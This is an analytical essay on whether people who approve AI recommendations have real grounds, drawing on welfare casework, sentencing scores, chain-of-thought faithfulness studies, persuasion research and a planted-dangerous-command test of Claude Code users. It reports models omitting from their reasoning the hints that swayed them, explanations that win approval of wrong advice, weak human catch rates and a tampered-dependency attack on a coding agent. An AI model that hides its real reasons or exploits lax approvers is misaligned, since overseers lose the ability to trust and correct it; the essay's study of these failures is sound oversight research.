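A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the result to be different. The agency might tell a family that their payments would resume if the second earner moved out. Pamuk accepts that such advice is useful to people because it shows them how to get something they want. But it doesn't show them whether the decision was justified, so they have to take it on authority, and whoever selects the advice gains influence over how they live. She imagines a child-protection algorithm telling parents that they must enter treatment or move house to keep their child. The parents would have little choice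 but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them.

Her other example is a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half there were reports of 1,400 visa revocations, and the students received no evidence or grounds. A counterfactual explanation might tell a student which phrases to delete. That could protect later students' visas, but it would also frighten them out of saying lawful things, and it wouldn't show whether the policy was defensible.

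Transparency, the other kind, means disclosing how the model works, often using a simpler model that approximates it. Pamuk thinks this gives people too many technical details and too little idea of what they mean. Officials often can't interpret the details either, so they rely on contractors, who may be the same companies that built the system. These contractors have their own interests and can choose what to emphasise. Disclosure therefore makes the government more open but leaves the public dependent on experts it can't easily hold to account.

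Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about a tool that scores the risk to children reported to its child-welfare service. It released much of its data, described its methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool's predictions are racially biased, and Pamuk complains that officials never publicly defended the choices and trade-offs behind the tool.

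She wants officials to give what she calls a system-level justification, in which they publicly defend the system's aim, how its developers trained it for that aim and how well they did so, and who gains and loses from its use. The welfare agency would have to defend the rate of wrongful stops it accepts, and say whether its mistakes fall mainly on families whose relatives come and go. Citizens needn't all accept the answers, but they must be able to challenge them in hearings, through their representatives or by protesting, and to sanction the officials responsible.

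Pamuk's best example comes from the United Kingdom, where the government used an algorithm to assign school-leaving grades after the A-level exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm relied on each school's past results and on how students ranked within their school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools were hurt most. The government explained that it had designed the system to limit grade inflation, which let people trace the unfair results to the government's choices. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

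Pamuk argues that this algorithm met Lazar's requirements. The education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate by race, sex or any other legally protected category. She calls Lazar's approach "forensic" because it checks decisions against existing standards. She thinks citizens should instead be able to decide for themselves what counts as fair.

I doubt that Lazar would have to approve of the A-level algorithm. He objects to distinctions based on any morally irrelevant feature, whether or not the law protects it, and the results of earlier students at the same school seem to be such a feature. He also wants the value judgements in a system's design to be on public record so that people can object to them. But Pamuk is right that somebody has to decide which features are irrelevant, and a lawyer working from a checklist may not be the best person to do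 it.

Under Pamuk's proposal, Parliament could debate the welfare software and accept its error rate, and the mother would still have lost her payments over a brother who never lived with her. She needs a way to correct her own case as well as a vote on the system. Families like hers may also find it harder to protest. The A-level students got their results together and could see that others had the same complaint, but families lose benefits one at a time and may never meet. Pamuk presents her proposal as a supplement to legal challenges and accepts that it depends on an engaged public with effective ways to sanction officials.

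### Two offices

Two invented welfare offices illustrate this view. In the first, officers investigate every case, understand the income rules thoroughly and could explain any decision they make. But they don't publish the rules or record their reasons. When they stop a family's payments, they notify the family by letter without giving a reason, and the family can't appeal.

Officers in the second office understand little and usually follow the software. The office publishes its rules, and each letter states the facts behind the decision, such as "payroll records list a second earner at your address since March". An independent appeal body can examine the evidence and restore the payments. If the brother never lived with the family, a careful officer in the first office might well find this out before stopping the payments. The second office would probably stop them by mistake, but the mother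 would know from the letter to send in her brother's lease.

| View | The first office | The second office |
|---|---|---|
| The approver must grasp the reasons | The officers judge well and could endorse their decisions, although they don't explain them | The officers approve decisions without being able to endorse them |
| Well-founded reliance is enough | Acceptable if the office makes few mistakes | Acceptable if few mistakes remain after appeals |
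| A machine cannot vouch | A competent person has judged each case, but has given the family no reasons that they can hold her to | The office has made a claim to the family, but may lack good grounds for it |
| Legitimacy needs public reasons and the power to contest | Illegitimate, even if every decision is correct | Legitimate, if families can really use the appeal |

Which office makes fewer lasting mistakes depends heavily on how many families appeal. Suppose that each office stops payments to 1,000 families, the first wrongly in 30 cases and the second in 60. If 40 of those 60 families appeal and 36 win, 24 wrongful stops remain, fewer than the first office's 30. If only 15 appeal and 13 win, 47 remain. The families most likely to give up may be those who are ill, don't read the language well or can't afford the bus fare to a hearing. Even families who win may have missed their rent,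 unless the office keeps paying them until the appeal is over.

The first office would also be easier to improve. Its officers already know their reasons and would only have to write them down and let somebody review them. The second office would have to train its officers or find better ones. Its appeals work only if the appeal body understands the cases. If that body also followed the software, families could contest decisions but would have little chance of changing them. So a procedure can make up for officers' limited understanding only if someone with the power to reverse their decisions understands the cases better than they do.

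### Discretion without recorded reasons in Virginia

Virginia's criminal courts resembled both offices in that the sentencing guidelines were public, but judges didn't have to explain some of their most important choices. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies what happened when these courts began using a score that predicts reoffending. Virginia introduced the score statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences, if they had no violent convictions and the guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of this group out of jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

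Judges had to give written reasons only for sentences outside the guideline range. The new policy widened that range for low-risk defendants to include both the original sentence and the alternative, so a judge could jail a low-risk defendant or spare him jail without giving written reasons.

Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants whose scores were just above or below the cutoff, and who were therefore very similar apart from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for an alternative punishment were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the score influenced judges, but fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative got one.

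They then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Overall, eligible defendants went to jail or prison as often as before, and for as long. The policy shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration.

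Judges departed from the score in systematic ways. Youth raises the risk score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. The policy raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities grew across the state, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

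Lumbroso sees this as a failure of record-keeping. Because the rules didn't require judges to record their reasons for these choices, nobody could audit the decisions one by one, and the racial pattern emerged only when economists analysed thousands of cases. A judge could openly defend sparing a nineteen-year-old because young people are less culpable, but not sparing someone because he is white. If the judge records no reason, an outsider can't tell which of the two applied. Many judges also told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have. That may well influence a sentence, but few judges would want to give it to a defendant as the reason.

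Lumbroso's reading needs some qualification, because a judge who went below the guideline range for a high-scoring defendant did have to give a written reason. Some of the leniency towards white defendants may therefore have been recorded. No one tested whether a stricter rule would have reduced the disparities, and judges might simply have written "good prospects of reform" in more of their files. Written reasons would have given a defendant something to dispute, but no single defendant could have discovered the racial pattern from his own file. The public needed statistics about the whole system to see it, as Pamuk would expect.

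### Approvals that exercise no public power

Lazar's argument is about power over other people, so it doesn't apply to an approval that affects only the approver. A programmer who lets a coding agent rename the photos on her own laptop owes nobody an explanation. Lazar also exempts some choices that affect others but are entirely one's own to make, such as whom to give a present to. A man who breaks off his engagement because a chatbot recommended it may be foolish and unkind, but he hasn't exercised illegitimate power.

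Companies are harder to classify. Lazar distinguishes three ways in which a community can authorise power. Public authorities act in its name. Some companies act on its behalf, doing work a public authority could have done, such as removing hate speech from a website. He holds these companies to much the same standards as the state. Other companies act only by the community's leave. The community allows them to use their power, but they don't represent it. They must show that they have permission, but may not have to meet the standards of procedural legitimacy.

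A letting agent who rejects a tenant on an AI system's advice probably belongs in the last group. That classification seems too lenient if every agent in town uses the same system, since the tenant could lose as much as a family that loses its benefits. The agents might reply that she agreed to their terms when she applied. Lazar doubts that such agreement justifies much, because it counts only if the person had a reasonable alternative.

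When the stakes are low, the powerful have less to explain, but they may still have to explain something. If software suggests which letters a council should answer first, a published description of how it sorts them may be enough. Small effects can still add up to considerable power, though. If the software delayed every letter from one district by a week, hardly anyone would appeal against a single delay, and the council would find the problem only by comparing districts.

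This view is also little help in judging some important approvals. A mathematician who approves an AI-written proof for publication isn't coercing anybody, but her approval is worthless if she hasn't checked the proof and has no other good reason to think it correct. It is useful that readers can contest it afterwards, but a fair procedure can't make an invalid proof valid.

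## Do machine-generated explanations give the approver the grounds?

The benefits officer may never meet the software's engineers or read an audit of it, but every file comes with a paragraph of reasons. If these are real grounds for stopping the payments, she can check them, give them to the family and defend them on appeal. Otherwise the paragraph may do harm, because she may see less need to telephone the landlord after reading a plausible explanation.

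An explanation like this can fail in three ways:

- It is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't state what led the software to its output. The software might have flagged the family because the agency has stopped many payments in their postcode, and then produced a paragraph about payroll records.
- It gives a bad reason. The payroll record may really have produced the recommendation, but a postal address doesn't show where somebody lives.
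- It persuades the officer without helping her to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. She approves more often after reading such paragraphs, whether or not the family is eligible.

An explanation can have one of these faults without the others. A recommendation that was actually based on the postcode could come with a good argument. An explanation that accurately reports a bad reason could even be useful, if the officer notices that the reason is bad.

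### Whether models state what influenced them

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Researchers mostly can't read the underlying computation to compare it with these steps, so they plant hints in the prompt. For example, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the remark probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the remark.

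Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in the model's reasoning in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a long, careful-looking explanation was not a sign that the hint had been disclosed.

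Those two models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also depends on how researchers classify the reasoning. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

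The officer would see less than these researchers saw. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things an observer might have: the model's internal computation, its raw chain of thought, a processed version of that chain, and the explanation that users read, which is what the officer's paragraph is. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortions. For example, a summary might leave out hedges and changes of course in the reasoning.

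A second study suggests that a model's visible answer can leave out much of what appears in its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which did best in *Lie to Me*, was among the worst here, with the hint appearing only in the reasoning in 92.5% of its cases.

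Young detected acknowledgements by searching for keywords. Some of these ("consistent", "pattern", "source") are ordinary words that a long chain of thought will often contain by chance, so the real gap may be smaller. But chance seems unlikely to explain the result for hints that offered a model improperly obtained information, where keywords such as "stolen", "leaked" and "unauthorized" appeared only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

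### Predicting what a model will do next

Planting hints is becoming a less effective way to test whether explanations are faithful, because the hints affect newer models' answers less often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose testing instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features. A separate model, acting as the observer, predicts the first model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

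$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10/30, or a third. A gain of 1 would mean that the explanation made the observer's predictions perfect, and a negative gain would mean that it made the observer less accurate.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. So the explanations carried information about how the models decide, but they left most of the observers' mistakes uncorrected. No explanation could have prevented all of these mistakes, because some models answer the same question differently on different occasions. For Qwen3-32B, the highest gain that any explanation could have achieved was about 78%, and the actual gain was 36%.

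However, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and steering it into four women. It didn't steer, explaining that one shouldn't take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it steered into the men. The average gain on moral dilemmas like this was only 6%, compared with 43% on diagnosing diabetes.

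Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and it fell by less in the other families. A few points of the gain therefore seem to reflect some access that models have to their own workings, but most of it came from information that an outsider could have supplied by inferring a likely reason from the case and the answer.

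An agency can't easily look up how faithful its own system is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but run and present them differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include them in its safety reports for its most advanced models. Even a general figure would be of little use for welfare files, because gains vary from 6% to 43% between subjects, so the agency would have to run the test on its own files.

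### Unfaithful explanations that are still good arguments

Suppose the postcode did produce the recommendation, and the brother did move in. The paragraph is then unfaithful, but everything in it is true and it supports the conclusion. If the officer confirms that he lives there and applies the income rule, she has good grounds for stopping the payments, wherever the recommendation came from. People often treat each other's arguments this way. A barrister may argue a point only because a client is paying her, and the judge can still find the argument sound. (A formal proof is the extreme case, since a reader who can check every step has no need to know how anybody thought of it.)

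This defence covers only what the officer can check. She can compare two incomes with a limit, but nothing on her screen confirms that the brother lives with the family, and the whole argument depends on that. She also has to consider what the paragraph leaves out, because a system that can argue plausibly for almost any conclusion can do so by selecting only the true facts that support it.

An unfaithful explanation can be good enough for deciding whether a family is eligible, but not for deciding whether the agency should be using the software. If the postcode determines whom the software flags, families with the same incomes in other districts will keep their payments. The agency would then be treating similar families differently, even if each decision to stop payments rested on a sound argument. Like the racial disparities in Virginia's sentencing, this wouldn't show in any single file.

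An approver who has all the evidence may still need expertise to recognise a bad reason. Li and colleagues describe a model's plausible-sounding but mistaken analysis of some computer code, according to which null characters hidden in the input could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. This can't happen, because the functions that measure the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the program never copies more than it has measured. Three OpenAI models acting as a jury accepted the analysis even though they had the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, while two human reviewers rejected it.

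Across analyses by three models, the jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. On one model's analyses, the jury's verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. When Li and colleagues required the jury to quote code in support of each step, it labelled almost nothing correct. These samples are small, and stronger judges may do better. Still, an agency that plans to have a second model vet the paragraphs before its officers see them should first test whether that model can distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

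### Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike

The officer could accept some unfaithful paragraphs if reading them helped her spot wrong recommendations. The best-known evidence that reading them might not help predates current language models. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. People working with the system did better than either did alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement.

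An agency could easily miss such an effect. Suppose the software recommends stopping payments to 1,000 families and is right about 950 of them. Without explanations, officers approve 90% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they approve 98% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Right stops approved | Wrong stops approved | Decisions that are correct |
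|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 855 | 30 | 87.5% |
| With explanations | 931 | 40 | 94.1% |

The agency would see its officers' accuracy rise by nearly seven points and might well consider this a success, although ten more eligible families would have lost their income. The officers have become more willing to approve, but no better at telling the cases apart, and greater willingness to approve improves average accuracy when the software is usually right.

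Later experiments found that some explanations do help. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking advice against that of accepting it. They tested this on 731 people solving mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easy compared with solving the maze. On this account, people who accept bad advice may have judged, sometimes reasonably, that checking isn't worth the trouble. The officer, with forty files a day, would often reach the same judgement about a paragraph that takes an afternoon to verify.

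The form of the explanation matters too. In a small study from the same year, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao, Wortman Vaughan and Bansal compared feature-based explanations, which show how much each input contributed to the output, with example-based ones, which show similar past cases and how they turned out. Feature-based explanations increased overreliance without improving decisions, while people who saw examples did better. Lumbroso suggests that this is because a list of weights gives readers nothing to check, whereas examples let them use their own reasoning. For the officer, a feature-based explanation might be a bar chart in which "address match" is the longest bar. An example-based one might be three earlier files in which a relative's wages appeared at a family's address, with a note of where each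 relative turned out to live. If two of the three had only collected their post there, she would know to ask whether the relative in this case does the same.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied the same question for language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their experiment with 308 people, explanations again increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on the incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained an inconsistency. The experiment partly replicates the 2021 result and suggests a remedy. If the paragraph linked to the payroll entry, the officer might see that the employer had recorded the address only for correspondence. Inconsistencies are harder to use, because nobody would add them deliberately and better models presumably produce fewer of them even when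 they are wrong.

Explanations can also make people more confident than they should be. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from a second look at the question. One participant changed a prediction after noticing that the explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the follow-up answer.

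The same study is a reason to be cautious about the more hopeful results from Mayne and colleagues, whose observers were all models. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations improved accuracy by around 15 percentage points for a strong model judge and 30 for a weak one, compared with two for people. A model judge and a human made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, on yes-or-no questions. An explanation that helps another model may therefore do little for the officer.

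### Moral advice with good reasons, no reasons and absurd ones

Explanations might matter more on moral questions, where people can often follow and judge the reasons without special training. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies in the United Kingdom that tested this. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants used a 100-point slider to say what the seller should do.

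In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o that argued either for keeping the promise or for taking the money. The advice moved their answers by about 13 points. The effect was the same whether they thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from a human with a doctorate in philosophy, although they rated the human as more trustworthy. In the second study, 490 people first tried a chatbot that gave either sensible or useless advice. The useless chatbot told one person who asked about lazy teammates that the group should hold daily sessions of interpretive dance. People rated the useless chatbot much lower, but its later advice about the dilemma swayed them just as much.

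The third study gave 663 people a recommendation to take the money and varied the reasons for it. One group got sensible reasons, another got a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead of reasons, and a third got absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply. People who got no reasons moved about 7 points towards taking the money, and those who got sensible reasons did not move significantly further. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from taking it, though Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people defer to each piece of advice unless something in it looks obviously wrong.

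The comparison between good reasons and none also calls for caution. The reported averages imply that the group with good reasons moved by roughly 10 points, so the study may have missed a small effect. The good reasons also weren't very informative. Anyone who reads that the laptop would fetch $100 more online already has the main argument for selling it there, so someone given a bare recommendation might supply that argument herself, and then she isn't purely deferring. Reasons might be more persuasive when the reader couldn't have thought of them. However, a separate study, *Justification Optional* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2026), also found that adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice about a moral dilemma made it no more persuasive.

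These results make it harder to tell whether an officer has endorsed a decision or only approved it. If she would have approved just as readily without a good paragraph of reasons, those reasons didn't move her, even if she agrees with them and sincerely tells the family that she decided because of them. Her own impression may be unreliable. In the third study, people who got good reasons were more likely to report that the reasons had made them rethink, although their answers had moved no further than those of people who got none. So an agency can't establish that its officers endorse decisions by asking whether they found the reasons convincing. It would have to check whether their decisions change when the reasons do. Testing for the abilities on Hills's list would check much the same thing.

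### How persuasive current systems are

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the laptop advice was only four sentences long. Conversations with language models can have larger and more lasting effects. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems did better than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

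None of this shows that AI systems persuade people of falsehoods. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, so ChatGPT probably left people with more accurate beliefs, and a donation is neither true nor false. But persuasive power isn't evidence of truth either. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, the same model wrote advice on both sides of each dilemma, and people moved towards whichever side they read.

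Like a second system's agreement, the officer's being persuaded is evidence that the recommendation is right only if it would happen less often when the recommendation was wrong. If the software's paragraphs convince her in 60% of the cases where its recommendation is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, being convinced should double her odds that the recommendation is right. If a later version convinces her in 98% of right cases and 95% of wrong ones, being convinced should hardly change her odds. More persuasive writing can therefore make her conviction less informative, even if the software's accuracy stays the same. She then needs to check something other than whether the paragraph seems convincing.

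### Language that secures approval and language that a reader can check

Lumbroso describes this problem by distinguishing cybernetic from epistemic language. Cybernetic language (from the Greek for "helmsman") coordinates action, and succeeds when the world comes to match the words, as with "Pass the salt." Epistemic language coordinates understanding, and succeeds when the words match the world and a hearer can check that they do. Both are legitimate, but a problem arises when something in the form of an explanation functions as an instruction, because it is then shaped to secure approval rather than to be true.

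A reader can't tell from a sentence alone whether it is an honest account or a way to avoid further questions. In Lumbroso's example, a coding agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. This could be either. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the system that no longer exists, anyone with access to the files can check whether that is true. If it is false, the older version might have been the right one to keep.

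Lumbroso concludes from this that every consequential choice should come with a statement of the condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form that a third party can test. He defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been given whatever the content. By that definition, the people who read about sentient laptops weren't quite rubber stamps, since some content did put them off.

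A stated condition might be invented too, so Lumbroso proposes a test with two parts:

1. A second reader, who took no part in the decision, sees only the record. For a stated change to the case, she predicts whether the decision would stay the same or flip, and points to what in the record supports her prediction.
2. Someone runs the same version of the model again on the original task, with and without the change, and without showing it the record. They then compare its behaviour with her prediction.

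Without the second part, a system could pass by writing records that sound coherent but are unrelated to what it does. The test resembles the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, except that the record has to name what would reverse the decision. Their results suggest that ordinary explanations would pass only sometimes.

The paragraph on the officer's screen does poorly even on the first part. A reader can predict that a lower income would reverse the recommendation, but she can't tell whether a lease elsewhere would, because the paragraph doesn't distinguish being listed at the address from living there. She also can't tell whether anything would be different if the family had reported the wages.

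A better paragraph might read: "The brother's wages count only if he lives with the family. The only evidence that he does is his employer's address record. Proof that he lives elsewhere would reverse this recommendation, and so would a joint income below the limit." The agency could test it with a few altered files:

| Change to the file | Prediction from the new paragraph | What a wrong prediction might mean |
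|---|---|---|
| Add a lease in the brother's name for another flat | The software no longer recommends a stop | The stated condition is decorative, or the software can't make use of leases |
| Cut his hours so that the joint income is below the limit | The software no longer recommends a stop | Something other than income is driving the result |
| Move the whole household to a different postcode | The software still recommends a stop | The postcode matters, and the paragraph leaves it out |
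| Change the family's telephone number | The software still recommends a stop | The software's answers are unstable, or it uses something irrelevant |

The postcode test could expose an unfaithful explanation that the officer would never detect from one file. The reference to a lease helps her more directly, because she learns from it what to ask for before she stops the payments, even if she knows nothing about how the software works.

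It is apparently hard to state what would show that a decision is wrong. When Lumbroso audited ten clauses meant to do this from his own working records, all ten described the consequences of being wrong instead. A welfare system might similarly write "if this is incorrect, the agency will have to repay the family", which is true of every file and so doesn't help the approver check any particular one.

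The test is also limited in principle, because it only compares the record with the model's behaviour. A system that always treats a postal address as a home, and always records that it does, would pass. Passing shows that an explanation is faithful in a practical sense, but somebody still has to judge whether the reason is good. Lumbroso hasn't yet run the test on any real decision, so nobody knows how current systems would score or whether better records would lead to better approvals.

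### An experiment that would settle more of the question

The studies with human readers used models from 2025 or earlier, and mostly asked members of the public about questions that didn't affect anyone. A more decisive experiment would use a current model, working caseworkers and closed files for which investigators have already established the truth. It would randomly assign the caseworkers to see one of the following:

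- the recommendation alone
- the recommendation with the kind of fluent paragraph that current systems produce
- the recommendation with a paragraph that names what would reverse it and links to the records
- the recommendation with the same records and no explanation.

The researchers would report separately how often each group approves right recommendations and how often it approves wrong ones. They would also measure the time taken and ask the caseworkers to decide altered versions of the same files. To test whether faithfulness matters to readers, they could replace some paragraphs with equally fluent ones from a model that had seen only the file and the recommendation.

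The main practical difficulty is that errors are rare. Suppose caseworkers approve 60% of wrong recommendations with the ordinary paragraph and 50% with the better one. The researchers would need about 390 judgements of wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if each caseworker judges several. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, each group would need nearly 8,000 files. The researchers could use fewer files by including a higher share of wrong recommendations, but caseworkers who see a mistake every few minutes will probably be more alert than they are in their normal work.

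If the paragraph that names a reversing condition led caseworkers to approve fewer wrong recommendations without approving many fewer right ones, that would be good evidence that a machine-generated explanation can give an approver usable grounds. If caseworkers did just as well with the records alone, the agency could delete the paragraph and show them only the payroll entry and the lease.

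## Do people who approve AI outputs catch the errors?

An approver can go wrong by approving a bad output or by refusing a sound one, and what her approval is worth depends on how often she does each. Suppose that a fraction *e* of an AI system's outputs are wrong before anyone reviews them. The approver catches a fraction *d* of the wrong outputs and refuses a fraction *r* of the sound ones. The share of errors among the outputs she approves is then

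$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d)+(1-e)(1-r)}$$

The top line counts the wrong outputs she approves, and the bottom line counts everything she approves.

When *d* equals *r*, the formula reduces to *e*, the error rate before review, so her approval carries no information. If the benefits officer refuses every tenth file in her queue without reading any of them, she can truthfully report that she catches 10% of the software's mistakes. But she also refuses 10% of its correct recommendations, so the stops she approves are as likely to be wrong as if she had approved every file. If *r* is larger than *d*, the approved outputs are more likely to be wrong than unreviewed ones.

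The formula also shows why a high approval rate is weak evidence of careful checking. An officer who approves 97% of her files may be clicking without reading, or she may be carefully reading the work of a system that is right 97% of the time. Average accuracy can also mislead. In the invented example where officers read fluent paragraphs of reasons, average accuracy rose, but the share of approved stops that were wrong also rose, from 3.4% to 4.1%.

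### One dangerous command per tester

Most organisations don't know what share of AI errors their approvers catch, because nobody tells them which outputs were wrong. Researchers can measure this by planting errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command.

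Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A separate program that automatically checks each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

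Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands or how common dangerous commands are in real work. To see what the catch rates would mean, suppose 1% of commands are dangerous and every kind of review refuses 3% of the safe ones.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Dangerous share of approved commands |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 1.00% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.98% |
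| Testers overall | 13.6% | 0.89% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 0.86% |
| Automatic check | 89% | 0.11% |

On these assumptions, a tester's approval of a command would be almost no evidence that it was safe. The 3% figure has some basis, since Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of permission prompts and most prompts are presumably for safe commands, but it is only a guess for the automatic check. A check that refused 20% of sound commands would look nearly as good in the table, because the dangerous share would still be only 0.14%. But it would also block a fifth of the agent's harmless work, which the last column doesn't show.

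The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to programmers in general. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the result when it announced that the automatic check would replace manual approval as the default for many customers, so a low human score suited it. It also decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and a company's own check may do well against dangers the company has already thought of. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where deleting a folder would not have harmed them, and they might take more care with their own projects. But people may also be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated.

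Correcting for all this might change the figure a great deal, but approval might still not be a strong safeguard. On the same assumptions, if people protecting their own work caught half of the dangerous commands, 0.52% of the commands they approved would still be dangerous.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after approving one thing after another. But Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw the dangerous command late, or whether the timing was random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Tired testers may also have refused fewer safe commands, in which case they approved more dangerous ones because they had become readier to approve anything, not necessarily because they had become worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

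### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. One plausible explanation is that people are better at judging what they can understand. A programmer can tell from a plan whether the agent has misunderstood the task, but a command may mean little to her even if she can read it.

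*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user can't tell from a command what it will do. An agent asks to build a project that relies on outside software an attacker has tampered with. During the build, the tampered software reads the user's login key and changes her settings. The prompt shows her only the ordinary build command, so she could understand every word of it and still not know what she was approving.

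The two rejection rates don't show that understanding explains the gap between them, because they also depend on how many plans and commands deserve rejection. Suppose a user rejects 80% of the plans and commands he should reject and 2% of those he should approve. If 1% of commands and 47% of plans deserve rejection, he will reject about 3% of commands and 39% of plans, even though he judges both equally well. If understanding does explain the gap, organisations should ask people to approve plans and leave the individual steps to something else.

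It wouldn't be very surprising if nearly half of all plans deserved refusal in this sense, because a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted. He may prefer a different database or want the agent to change fewer files. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't done anything yet, and it lets him explain what he wants. So many of the rejections may reflect taste rather than a mistake that anyone caught.

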